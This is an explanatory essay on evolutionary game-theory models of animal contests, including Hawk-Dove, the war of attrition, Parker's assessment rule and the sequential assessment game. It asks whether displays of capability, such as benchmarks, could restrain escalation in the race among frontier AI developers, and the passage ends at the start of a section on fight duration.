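# Animal assessment contests and the AI race: can displays of capability stop escalation?

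## Contests, displays and the AI race

In biology, a contest is a dispute between two or more animals over a prize that they cannot all have, such as a mate, a territory or a piece of food. Many contests end without a serious fight. The rivals roar, circle or push, and then one leaves. Since the 1970s biologists have explained this restraint with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A central part of the explanation is assessment. Each animal estimates its strength relative to its rival's, and the weaker one gives up early. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also compete for prizes and publish evidence of their strength. Whether that evidence could restrain their race in the same way depends on details of the biological models, including what the loser of a contest keeps.

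### Why armed animals hold back

The theory began with a puzzle about weapons that animals have but do not use. Maynard Smith and Price listed several cases in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). In many snake species, males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together, but do not attack when a rival turns and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx has long horns that point backwards, so two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

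Biologists at the time usually explained restraint in animal fights by saying that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. John Maynard Smith, a British evolutionary biologist, and George Price, a theorist who had come to biology from another field, thought this explanation was weak. Selection acts mostly on individuals, and an animal that used its weapons would seem likely to win more mates and leave more offspring, whatever happened to the species. A good explanation had to show that restraint benefits the animal that holds back.

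They tested the idea by simulating two thousand contests on a computer for each pairing of five strategies. A win scored 60 points and a serious injury scored −100; an animal that retreated unhurt lost nothing and gained a little for the time it saved. "Hawk", which always fought dangerously, averaged −19.5 against other Hawks. "Mouse", which fled at the first dangerous move, averaged +19.5 against Hawks, so a population of Hawks would not last. The most successful strategy was "Retaliator", which began harmlessly and fought dangerously only in reply to an attack. The geneticists Gale and Eaves soon found that a mixture of Hawks and "Bullies", which attack but back off when the rival hits back, could be stable too, so the details proved less secure than the main result.

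The result also depended on what an animal lost by retreating. Maynard Smith and Price noted that Hawk would become the best strategy if retreating did an animal as much harm as serious injury, as in a species where each animal fights once in its life and has no second chance to breed. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, conclude from fifty years of later work that an animal's prospects of breeding later matter more than the threat of retaliation. Newly emerged honeybee queens, for example, fight to the death for a colony that at most one of them can inherit.

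### Payoffs and stable strategies

Payoffs in these models are changes in an animal's expected number of offspring. Maynard Smith (1974) pointed out in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that this gives biologists an advantage over students of human conflict, because a meal and a wound can be measured on the same scale, whereas nobody has an agreed way to weigh money against death. The value of winning is always relative to the alternative. For a bird disputing a territory, it is the breeding success the bird can expect there minus what it can expect in the next-best place.

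An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once a whole population follows it. Write E(I, J) for the average payoff to an animal that plays strategy I against a rival that plays J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, nearly every rival plays I, so J fails if it does worse against I than I does against itself. If the two do equally well, J can spread by chance until its players start to meet each other, and I must then do better than J in contests against J. The test covers only the alternatives that the modeller has thought to include. It also requires no foresight from the animals: "natural selection replaces reason", in the words of Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*

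### Hawks and Doves

The best-known model of animal conflict is a one-move simplification of the 1973 simulation. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) give each animal two options. A Hawk escalates and continues until it is injured or its rival retreats. A Dove displays, and retreats if its rival escalates. V is the value of winning, and D is the loss from injury.

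When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing D. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the prize at no cost. Two Doves settle the matter by display, and each wins half the time. The payoffs to the animal named on the left are therefore:

| | Rival escalates | Rival displays |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalate** | (V − D)/2 | V |
| **Display** | 0 | V/2 |

If V is larger than D, escalation pays better against either kind of rival, and every animal escalates. If D is larger than V, neither option is stable alone. A lone Hawk among Doves earns V while they earn V/2, and a lone Dove among Hawks earns nothing while they make a loss. What is stable is a mixture, in which animals escalate with some probability P. At that point the two options must pay equally, since otherwise selection would favour one of them:

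P(V − D)/2 + (1 − P)V = (1 − P)V/2

This simplifies to P = V/D. Every strategy does equally well against this mixture, so the mixture is stable only if it does better against any mutant than the mutant does against its own kind. Against a mutant that escalates with a different probability P′, the mixture earns D(P − P′)²/2 more than the mutant does, which is always positive. Maynard Smith and Parker also measure how risky fighting is with the ratio a = D/V. When a is above 1, the stable escalation rate is 1/a.

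Suppose that winning is worth 20 and injury costs 100. Then a is 5, and each animal escalates 20% of the time. Both escalate in 4% of contests, which leads to a damaging fight, and both display in 64%. The average payoff is 8. It would be 10 if every animal always displayed, so the stable outcome is not the best one for the group. If the prize doubles to 40, each animal escalates 40% of the time, and damaging fights occur in 16% of contests. As long as V is below D, the frequency of these fights grows with the square of the prize.

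None of this requires an animal to know anything about its rival. The contestants are equally strong, and only the risk of injury limits escalation.

### The war of attrition

Some contests involve no risk of injury, only a loss of time and energy. The animal that persists longer wins. Maynard Smith and Price sketched this second model in 1973, and Maynard Smith worked it out in full the next year, assuming that both sides keep losing time and energy until one quits. If A will accept a loss of up to m(A), and B only a smaller loss of m(B), then A gains V − m(B) and B loses m(B).

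No fixed limit is stable. If every animal quits at the same cost, a mutant that holds on slightly longer wins every time. If the common limit is above V/2, an animal that leaves at once also does better than the rest, who lose on average. The stable strategy is to vary, with limits x that follow an exponential distribution:

p(x) = (1/V) e^(−x/V)

In practice this means each animal has the same chance of giving up at each moment, however long the contest has lasted. Most animals leave fairly early, but about 37% are willing to spend more than the prize is worth. On average each contestant spends V/2 for an even chance of winning V, so the expected gain is zero. For a prize worth 20, the two rivals together spend 20 on average.

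An animal in this position should also hide how long it means to stay, because a rival that saw it weakening would wait for it to leave. Maynard Smith found some support in a study of Siamese fighting fish, whose contests varied greatly in length and whose eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end. Evidence from dung flies is more mixed. The time males spend waiting at a cowpat for females follows the predicted exponential curve. Struggles between two males over one female also seemed to fit roughly, but *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) recounts that they turned out more likely to be unequal contests favouring the male already in possession. An exponential curve is therefore weak evidence that the rivals were evenly matched.

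### Where assessment entered

In his 1974 paper, Maynard Smith used "display" narrowly to mean a contest without decisive physical contact that gave the rivals little or no information about who would win a real fight. He treated the pushing matches of deer separately, because the larger and healthier animal wins them. In his model, displays take up time but reveal nothing about strength.

Assessment came from Geoffrey Parker, a zoologist who had watched male dung flies fight and had rarely seen an even match. Parker had already drafted a theory of contests when he read the 1973 paper, and he noticed that its contestants were equal in every respect. His own version appeared in 1974, in the same journal issue as Maynard Smith's. It introduced what biologists now call resource-holding potential, meaning the ability to win if a contest escalates; "strength" is the plainer word. Parker (2019),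 in *So we all choose our own assessment rules?*, restates the rule he proposed. Let V(A) and V(B) be what the prize is worth to each contestant, and c(A) and c(B) the rates at which fighting costs them. Then B should withdraw if

V(B)/c(B) < V(A)/c(A).

A stronger animal wears down more slowly, so it can continue for longer, and an animal that values the prize more has reason to continue for longer. Contestants that can estimate strength and motivation don't need to fight to the end to find out who would win. Funnel-web spiders do something like this when they dispute a web. They vibrate it early in the fight, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider retreats. Maynard Smith reported that gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back could turn a likely loser into a winner.

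"Assessment game" here means any model in which the parties estimate their relative strength and act on the estimate. The starting points are Parker's 1974 argument and the joint paper of 1976, which showed how a difference between rivals can settle a contest without escalation. The basic Hawk-Dove game and the war of attrition are not assessment games, although later models build on both. The "sequential assessment game" is a later assessment game in which rivals improve their estimates over repeated exchanges.

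### The same question about AI developers

Ideas about conflict have passed between biology and politics before. Price knew the Cold War literature on deterrence, and Leimar and McNamara think it inspired the Retaliator strategy. In the other direction, *What Determines the Duration of War?* applied a statistical method from the study of animal contests to data on wars between states. Applying these ideas to companies is a further step, because companies reason, copy one another and answer to investors.

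A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. In December 2026, three American companies clearly qualify. They are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Commentators disagree about which of them are in contention. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, names Anthropic and Google, arguing that OpenAI now has poorer access to capital. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also sees a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best public models tie on an index of capability from the research group Epoch AI. The two writers measure different kinds of strength, and a developer assessing its rivals would also have to choose which kind to measure.

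Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that the companies are competing for talent, the best models, the highest test scores, artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and recursive self-improvement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own. The companies also compete for revenue and customers. By Pejic's figures, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, and Anthropic had 55% of what businesses spent on direct access to language models.

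V depends on which of these prizes is at stake. Rivals can divide a market, and the company in second place keeps its customers. But if the first developer to reach recursive self-improvement pulled permanently ahead, second place might be worth very little, and V would be far larger.

The terms of the animal models correspond to the AI race roughly as follows.

| Term | Between animals | Between frontier developers |
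|---|---|---|
| Prize (V) | Mate, territory or food, compared with the next-best option | Leadership in AI, compared with second place |
| Strength | Size, weapons, condition | Computing power, staff, money, research methods, unreleased models |
| Display | Roaring, shaking a web | Benchmark scores, demonstrations, announced investments |
| Escalation | A damaging fight | Spending more, cutting safety work or releasing sooner in order to win |
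| Injury (D) | A wound | Ruinous losses, a serious accident, or a catastrophe that harms everyone |
| Retreat | Leaving the prize to the rival | Slowing down, stopping, or giving up frontier training |

It is hard to say what corresponds to injury in the AI race. In the Hawk-Dove game, a fight injures one contestant, and an animal that has already left is safe. Spending on AI looks more like the war of attrition, in which winners and losers both use up resources. Parekh puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. A catastrophe from AI fits neither model, because it could also harm companies that had dropped out of the race.

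At least one AI company has recently made a partial retreat. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model, the first large stage of building it, until at least January 2027 over safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial", and the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). That description makes sense if the leading American companies are usually only months apart, as Amodei estimates in an essay covered in Chinese by 爱范儿 (2026, *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了*). But Anthropic remains in the race, and it attributed the delay to its own safety standard. In an assessment game, the weaker party withdraws because it has judged its rival to be stronger,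 and nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic made such a judgement.

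## How a known difference in strength settles a contest

In 1974, Parker proposed a rule under which an animal withdraws when its rival can sustain the contest for longer. Even if such a rule benefited every animal in a population, it might fail because a mutant that ignored it could do better. In their 1976 paper, Maynard Smith and Parker worked out when a population can keep to the rule that the weaker rival gives way. This depends on how likely the stronger rival is to win a fight and how harmful an injury is compared with the value of the prize.

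### Three kinds of difference

Rivals can differ in what they stand to gain. A bird that has explored a territory, settled boundaries with its neighbours and built a nest loses more by leaving than a newcomer does. Rivals can also differ in strength, through size, weapons or circumstances, as when one insect has a better position than another in a struggle. Finally, they can differ in ways that affect neither the prize nor the fight, such as which arrived first, which Maynard Smith and Parker called an uncorrelated asymmetry. They could not offer a pure example, since almost any real difference probably affects the prize or the fight slightly.

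Even a difference that has no effect on a fight, such as which animal arrived first, can settle a contest. Suppose that the loss from injury, D, is greater than the value of the prize, V, and that in every contest the first arrival escalates and the latecomer retreats. A latecomer that fought instead would be equally likely to gain V or lose D, so it would be worse off on average. A first arrival that only displayed would expect V/2 instead of V, so neither animal has a reason to change. The opposite convention, in which the latecomer always wins, is stable for the same reason. Maynard Smith later compared this to animals tossing a coin. A difference in strength can therefore end contests even when it is too small to have much effect on a fight.

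### A contest between unequal rivals

In the model of unequal strength, both rivals know which is stronger. If both escalate, the stronger wins with probability x > 0.5, and the loser suffers the injury. An animal may be stronger in one contest and weaker in the next, so a strategy has to cover both positions. Each cell below lists the stronger animal's payoff first.

| | Weaker escalates | Weaker displays |
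|---|---|---|
| **Stronger escalates** | xV − (1 − x)D; (1 − x)V − xD | V; 0 |
| **Stronger displays** | 0; V | V/2; V/2 |

Take a population that follows the rule "escalate if stronger, retreat if weaker". The stronger animal gets V, and would get only V/2 by displaying, so it has no reason to change. The weaker animal gets nothing. If it fought, it would expect (1 − x)V − xD. It does better to retreat when this is negative, which means that xD is larger than (1 − x)V. With a = D/V, the rule is therefore stable when

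a > (1 − x)/x.

If a is below this threshold, a fight is worth having even for the weaker animal, and therefore for the stronger one too, so both escalate every time.

Mixed strategies are stable between equals, but not when both animals know which is stronger. Between equals, a mutant that escalates more often than the rest gets into more fights with its own kind, which limits its spread. When two mutants that follow "escalate if stronger, retreat if weaker" meet, the weaker one retreats and neither is injured, so this strategy can displace any mixture.

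The threshold falls quickly as fights become more one-sided:

| Stronger rival's chance of winning (x) | Weaker retreats if a is above | Largest prize for which it retreats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.2 times the cost of injury |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 times |

A small known difference between close rivals can have a large effect. In the earlier Hawk-Dove example (V = 20, D = 100), equal rivals have damaging fights in 4% of contests and gain 8 on average. If one of them has a 55% chance of winning, and both know which one, the fights disappear and the average gain rises to 10.

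But this restraint can end abruptly. With the same cost of injury and the same 55% chance that the stronger animal wins, the weaker animal retreats when the prize is worth 120 and fights when it is worth 125. At 125 every contest becomes a damaging fight, and the average gain is 12.5, compared with 62.5 if the weaker animal still gave way. Between equals, by contrast, fights gradually become more frequent as the prize grows.

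Frontier developers may be close rivals. If they are only months apart, and a lead of a few months only slightly improves the chance of winning, then x is not far above 0.5. The developer behind would then have a reason to race if the prize were worth slightly more than what it could lose. Even with a one-in-ten chance of winning, a developer would race if it valued permanent leadership at more than nine times its possible loss.

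### Assessor, and what assessment costs

Biologists call the rule in this model "Assessor". *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)*, teaching notes from the University of Helsinki, defines it as playing Hawk if you are the stronger and Dove if you are the weaker. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Maynard Smith, 1982) places such contests in a wider classification. Its chapter *Asymmetric games* begins with contests in which both rivals know their positions for certain, like an owner and an intruder. The next chapter on asymmetric games deals with rivals that have to find out which of them is stronger. If assessment gives them an unambiguous answer, they settle the contest without escalation, as in the 1976 model. Maynard Smith saw "considerable theoretical difficulties" where the answer remained uncertain.

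An animal may also lose something by finding out how strong its rival is. In *Game theory elucidates how competitive dynamics mediate animal social networks*, Dubois (2024) modelled animals that compete for food, where a rival can start eating while the other animal is still sizing it up. An animal that always fought, or never did, would avoid this loss.

Geritz (2016), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, a course that shares its title with the book, set students the problem of whether Assessor survives such a cost. Call the cost k. When two Assessors meet, each expects V/2 − k. An animal that always displays expects V/4 against an Assessor, because it shares the prize when it is the stronger and gets nothing when it is the weaker. An animal that always escalates wins V unopposed when it is the stronger, but has to fight when it is the weaker. Assessor is therefore stable only if k is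 below both

V/4 and [xD − (1 − x)V]/2.

Suppose again that x is 0.55 and an injured animal loses 100. For a prize of 20, Assessor is stable as long as an animal loses less than 5, a quarter of the prize, by assessing its rival. For a prize of 100 the limit is still 5, now only a twentieth of the prize, and for a prize of 120 it is 0.5. So when rivals are closely matched and the prize is large, animals must lose almost nothing by assessing their rivals, or those that fight without assessing will take over.

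### When the stronger rival retreats

The 1976 model has another stable outcome that seems absurd. Suppose that in every contest the weaker animal escalates and the stronger one retreats. A stronger animal that refused to retreat would expect xV − (1 − x)D. This is a loss whenever

a > x/(1 − x),

so above that threshold the reversed rule is stable as well. Maynard Smith and Parker called it "paradoxical", and called the ordinary rule the "common-sense" one. For x = 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9, the paradoxical rule needs a to be above about 1.2, 2.3 and 9.

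Three conditions make this possible. Injury has to be serious, both animals have to know for certain which of them is stronger, and strength has to be a poor guide to who would win. The population then never fights, and a strong animal that broke the convention would run a real risk of injury for a prize that isn't worth it. (At one point the paper rules out a paradoxical strategy whenever animals can judge the difference accurately, but its own derivation contradicts this.)

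There is good reason to doubt that evolution would lead to the paradoxical rule. Wherever that rule is stable, the common-sense rule is stable too, and it is easier to reach. Maynard Smith and Parker showed this for rivals that value the prize differently and compete by persistence, as in the war of attrition. If a population ignores the difference in value, a mutant that persists when it has more to gain can invade, but one that persists when it has less to gain cannot.

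The paradoxical rule also requires the rival with less to gain to be ready to bear a cost greater than the prize is worth to it. If the prize is worth 30 to one rival and 10 to the other, the second can win every time only if it is ready to bear a cost of more than 25. As long as every animal follows the rule, no fight tests that readiness, so selection does not maintain it. Parker and Rubenstein made this argument in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981). They found that if animals occasionally fight when they should retreat, selection adjusts their hidden willingness to fight until only the common-sense rule is stable.

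The best-known candidate in nature is *Oecobius civitas*, a small Mexican spider that lives on the undersides of rocks. When a disturbed spider enters another's hiding place, the owner leaves to find a new one instead of attacking, which can displace other spiders in turn. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams, 1998) showed that this behaviour could evolve if owners were only slightly more likely than intruders to win a fight. Nobody had measured whether *O. civitas* owners have such an advantage, so the paper offered this explanation as a conjecture.

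In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) let the value of a territory and the death rate depend on how often animals fight. Paradoxical conventions, in which owners give way to intruders, remained stable under some conditions. But when the population started with no respect for ownership, the most likely outcome was that intruders came to respect owners at least some of the time.

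### Mistaken estimates

Real animals misjudge one another. Maynard Smith and Parker could not solve a model with a continuous range of sizes and errors, so they used a much simpler one in which half the animals are large and half are small. Each animal judges whether its rival is smaller, the same size or larger. Some judgements are wrong, but only by one step, so no animal mistakes a larger rival for a smaller one.

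In the paper's main example, animals judge correctly two times in three, and a large animal always beats a small one. The strategy "escalate if the rival seems smaller, retreat if it seems larger" is then stable for any a between 6/29 (about 0.2) and 18. Below this range, winning the prize matters almost five times as much as avoiding injury, or more. An animal should then fight even a rival that seems larger, because the two may be equal. Above the range, injury is so harmful that an animal should not escalate even against a rival that seems smaller, because the two may be equal and the rival may also have misjudged its opponent as smaller.

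How an animal behaves towards a rival that seems equal depends on the risk. It always escalates when a is below 1, and always displays when a is above 8/3. In between, it escalates with probability (8 − 3a)/(5a). If a is 2, for example, it escalates 20% of the time.

The result changes surprisingly little when strength predicts victory less reliably. If a large animal beats a small one only two times in three, the same strategy is stable when a is between 2/3 and 18. The paradoxical strategy, which was impossible when large animals always won, is also stable when a is between about 2.3 and 18.

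Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished uncertainty about whether a trait predicts who would win a fight from uncertainty about how the two animals compare on that trait. Two rams that settle contests by horn size will agree on who should leave if both can see whose horns are larger, even if horn size is a poor guide to which ram would win a fight. If they cannot compare their horns reliably, both may escalate because each believes its own are larger.

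Ownership can settle a contest without predicting which animal would win a fight. Males of the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio zelicaon* hold hilltops in California, where females come to mate, and a stranger that arrives at an occupied hilltop soon retreats. There is no obvious reason why an owner should be the better fighter or have more to gain. A researcher named Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on the other days. After two weeks he released both there on the same day. Both now had reason to behave as owners, and they fought for a long time and damaged each other before one withdrew.

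The model also predicts how often both animals escalate. The table compares the results for perfect judgement and for judgement that is right two times in three, assuming that large animals always beat small ones.

| a | Unequal rivals, perfect judgement | Unequal rivals, two in three | Equal rivals, perfect judgement | Equal rivals, two in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 100% | 69% |
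| 2 | 0% | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 3% |

Errors in judging strength cause fights between unequal rivals that perfect judgement would have prevented, but they make fights between equals less common. Two equal animals that judge each other perfectly have no difference to settle the contest, whereas a mistake may lead one of them to leave. When errors are possible, an animal also has to be more careful with a rival that seems equal, because that rival may be larger. Half of all contests in this population are between equals, so when a is 2, errors reduce the total share of damaging fights from 12.5% to about 7%. Maynard Smith and Parker's general conclusion, that escalation is more frequent when animals cannot judge the difference reliably, therefore holds in this example mainly for unequal rivals.

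For AI developers, this means that agreement on a ranking matters more than its accuracy. A benchmark that predicted commercial or technical success rather badly could still settle a contest, as long as every developer accepted its ranking and losing the race would do more harm than the prize was worth. A more accurate benchmark would not help if each company interpreted the results in its own favour.

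### Why a weaker rival may attack

In all these calculations, D is how much worse it is to fight and lose than to retreat. Grafen (1987) objected in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that D depends on how the rest of the population behaves. Suppose that only the winners of contests breed, that adult size is fixed, and that everyone gives way to larger rivals. The smallest adult will then never breed if it does the same. Even dying in a fight would leave it with no fewer offspring than retreating, so D falls to zero, a falls with it, and the animal should fight however poor its chances.

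Grafen called this the "desperado effect". It arises when a rule puts some individuals permanently on the losing side. A rule based on size can do this, but a rule that favours older animals does not, because a young animal that waits will grow old. Grafen concluded that ownership can settle contests by convention only where no single outcome matters very much to the animals. Similarly, a developer that is behind has much less reason to hold back if it believes the leader is about to make its lead permanent than if it expects to catch up with its next model.

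Small animals do sometimes start fights with larger ones, a pattern that biologists have called a "Napoleon complex". One explanation, which Just and Morris proposed in 2003, is that the smaller animal overestimates its chances. Morrell (2004), in *Ownership Conflicts and Their Resolution*, showed that no such mistake is necessary. The model also appeared in an article by Morrell, Lindström and Ruxton (2005), in *Why are small males aggressive?*

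Each animal in this model can attack, display and fight back if the other attacks, or retreat. Both know that the smaller would win with probability p, which is below a half. Attacking first improves an animal's chances, and both fighters pay the cost of a fight whether they win or lose. An animal that retreats still has a probability F of finding another prize that nobody is contesting. The smaller animal should meet an attack with an attack of its own if

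F < p − (c − b)/V,

where c is the cost of fighting and b the cost of coming under attack while retreating. When this holds, it is stable for both animals to attack.

Suppose that the smaller animal's chance of winning, p, is 0.45, and that it loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting and a twentieth by being attacked as it retreats. It should then fight unless it has at least a 40% chance of finding another prize elsewhere. If fighting loses it three-tenths of the prize, the threshold drops to 20%. Small animals are thus as aggressive as large ones when they lose little by fighting, the odds are nearly even and alternatives are scarce.

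When alternatives are plentiful, the smaller animal can even be the more aggressive one. In the same example, suppose displaying reduces an animal's net gain by a tenth of the prize's value, fighting reduces it by three-tenths, and attacking first raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points. If the smaller animal displays, the larger one can expect at most 0.45 of the prize by staying, so it should leave if it has a better than 45% chance of finding an uncontested prize. This outcome resembles the paradoxical strategy, but it depends on good prospects elsewhere and does not require severe injury. The ordinary outcome, in which the smaller animal retreats, is always stable under the same conditions, so the model cannot predict which outcome will occur.

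Evidence from nature is limited. In one possible example from Morrell, older male snow buntings retreat from younger ones that are aggressive over food. Small animals may also start fights partly because experiments leave the loser nowhere to go. Rivals in the cichlid fish *Aequidens rivulatus* seem to read the signs of who will win accurately, yet they still escalate. When experimenters gave losers a way out of the arena, contests became shorter and escalated fighting disappeared.

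## Assessment in stages, and the evidence from animals

In the models described so far, animals judge each other before deciding whether to fight. But a ram cannot see how much energy its rival has stored, or how well it withstands a blow. The two can find out only by competing, which does damage, so each has to decide how much damage to accept in order to learn more.

### A contest in rounds

Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a contest of this kind at the end of their work on unequal rivals. Two animals meet in a series of rounds, like rams butting heads. The stronger one wins each round with probability x, and the loser of the round suffers some damage. Before the first round, each animal knows how unequal the pair is, but not which is stronger. An animal that loses the first round is certain to lose the next if x is 1, but has learned nothing about which is stronger if x is 0.5.

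They solved one numerical example, in which winning adds 10 to an animal's payoff and losing successive rounds subtracts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that animals respond only to the latest round, so a strategy is the first round at which a defeat makes the animal leave. The last column below follows from the same numbers.

| Stronger rival's chance of winning each round (x) | An animal leaves if it loses | Average damage to the pair |
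|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | the first round | 1 |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | the second round | 3 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | the third round | 7 |
| 0.5 | the first round (28% of animals) or the fourth (72%) | 9.4 |

The change between 0.9 and 0.95 illustrates the reasoning. Suppose one animal has just lost the first round, and every other animal leaves after losing that round. If x is 0.9, this animal has an 18% chance of winning the second round and taking the prize, an average gain of 1.8. It also has an 82% chance of losing another 2, an average loss of 1.64, so it should stay. If x is 0.95, its chance of winning the second round is only 9.5%, so it should leave.

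Evenly matched rivals therefore fight longest. When x is 0.5, about half of all contests go to the fourth round, and by then the two animals have together lost 15 over a prize worth 10. Parker and Rubenstein reached similar conclusions in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*. Selection favours short contests when rivals lose a lot by fighting relative to the value of the prize, when each round reveals a lot about strength, and when they are very unequal.

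Successive generations of AI models could count as rounds. If the leading developers' models are nearly equal, as Parekh's comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI suggests, a company that falls behind in one generation learns little about who will lead in the next. It therefore has reason to continue even if each generation costs more than the last.

### The sequential assessment game

In 1983 Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published a model in which animals combine everything they have observed. An animal that responded only to the latest round would ignore most of what it had learned. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 11 Web Topics*, an online companion to a textbook, explains the model step by step.

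Like Parker's rule, the model measures strength by c(A) and c(B), the rates at which competing wears the two animals down. A's relative strength is

θ = ln(c(B)/c(A)).

A's relative strength, θ, is positive if A is stronger and negative if A is weaker. B's relative strength is −θ. Neither animal knows θ at the start.

Each exchange of displays or blows gives an animal a sample of its relative strength, equal to the true value plus a random error. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The animal's estimate is the average of all its samples so far, and its standard error after n exchanges is σ/√n.

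For example, suppose σ is 1 and A's relative strength is −0.5, which means that A wears down about 1.6 times as fast as B. After one exchange, A has a 31% chance of wrongly estimating that it is the stronger. After 16 exchanges, the chance is about 2%.

An animal leaves when its estimate falls below a "giving-up line". At first this line is far below zero, because early estimates are unreliable and an animal that left at the first bad sign would often abandon a prize it could have won. The line rises towards zero as the estimates become more reliable, so a smaller apparent disadvantage is enough to make the animal leave.

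The model predicts that contests will last longer when rivals are closer in strength or make larger errors. Contests between near-equals should also vary more in length, and the slightly weaker animal should sometimes win. If competing takes more energy or causes more injury, the giving-up line moves up and contests become shorter. A more valuable prize has the opposite effect.

Enquist and colleagues extended the model in 1990 to animals that can choose between several kinds of behaviour. Riskier behaviour usually reveals more. A fish learns something about its rival's size when the two swim side by side, more when they beat their tails at each other, and still more when they wrestle with their mouths. It is most efficient to start with the least risky behaviour, repeat it until it adds little new information, and then move to a riskier one. Very unequal rivals should separate in an early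 phase, while evenly matched ones may go on to dangerous fighting. The length of a completed phase should not depend on how unequal the rivals are.

Likewise, if frontier developers are close in strength, better benchmarks might persuade a distant competitor to leave without restraining the leaders.

### Fights to the death

In the 1983 model, a contest always ends when one animal leaves. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (Enquist and Leimar, 1990) added the possibility that one contestant kills the other. Whether lethal fighting evolves depends partly on how much the prize is worth compared with the offspring an animal could still expect to have if it left and survived. Lethal fighting becomes likely when the prize is worth about as much as those offspring, or more.

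As in the Hawk-Dove game, escalation is worthwhile when V is larger than D, which here is the value of the animal's whole future. Some non-pollinating fig wasps seem to meet this condition. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) describe in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* how the males compete for females inside a fig. Losers rarely reproduce, and males commonly use their enlarged jaws to kill rivals.

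Moore et al. (2008) cite the 1990 paper for the further prediction that animals that risk a great deal for a very valuable prize may evolve strategies that do not involve assessing a rival at all. Assessment is useful only to an animal that might leave as a result.

### Stags and cichlids

Red deer stags can breed in several seasons, so they have more to lose than fig wasps, but their fights are still dangerous. In *The logical stag* (1979), Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues found that up to 6% of rutting stags suffer a permanent injury each year. Stags that fight successfully also reproduce more. Stags fight most often and most intensely where they have most to gain, and tend to avoid rivals they are unlikely to beat.

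This suggests that stags assess one another, but it doesn't show how. They may compare antlers, but Clutton-Brock's (1982) review, *The Functions of Antlers*, found compelling evidence only for the use of antlers as weapons. Stags present their antlers when they threaten each other, but animals commonly show their weapons in threats, whether or not rivals compare them. In experiments, stags that lost large parts of their antlers also lost rank and received more challenges. This shows that rivals will attack a disarmed stag, but not whether they compare intact antlers. Many studies that linked antler size to rank included animals of very different ages, so age could explain the link. In one of these studies, which used a penned group, two of the three three-year-old stags had been castrated.

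The evidence on roaring is better. Experiments had already shown that stags assess rivals by how often they roar when Garcia, Charlton and colleagues (2013) tested the pitch of roars in *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency*. Stags also respond to formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, which are lower in larger animals. They responded more strongly to recordings altered to sound like a larger stag.

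Garcia and colleagues tested eight stags that were guarding groups of females in Richmond Park, London. From a loudspeaker 40 to 70 metres away, they played each stag the roars of one unfamiliar male at four pitches, for 32 trials in all. The stags looked towards the loudspeaker in every trial, roared back in 30 and approached in 16. Pitch made no significant difference to any response, though an experiment with only eight animals could have missed a small effect. In adult stags pitch is unrelated to body size, so a stag that ignores it loses little information. In the earlier result on formants, the strong response to a large-sounding rival shows that a stag notices size, but not that it would leave a contest sooner.

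Staged fights between fish allow a more direct test, because experimenters can choose how unequal the rivals are. Enquist and Jakobsson (1986), in *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, paired cichlids of clearly different weights. As the model predicts, fights lasted longer and were more likely to go from tail-beating to mouth-wrestling when the difference in weight was smaller.

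*Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests* (1993) covered a wider range of pairs, from almost equal in weight to one fish weighing nearly five times as much as the other. The fish displayed side by side, then bit, wrestled and circled, in a consistent order. Fights were shorter when the fish were less equal in weight. Phases that ended in escalation lasted equally long whatever the weight ratio, which is one of the model's more distinctive predictions. The fit was not perfect, as behaviours overlapped in time and fights varied in length more than the model could explain.

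### Why the length of a fight proves little

Fights between unequal rivals can be shorter than fights between equal ones even when neither animal has any information about the other. For years, biologists treated the shorter fights as evidence of assessment.

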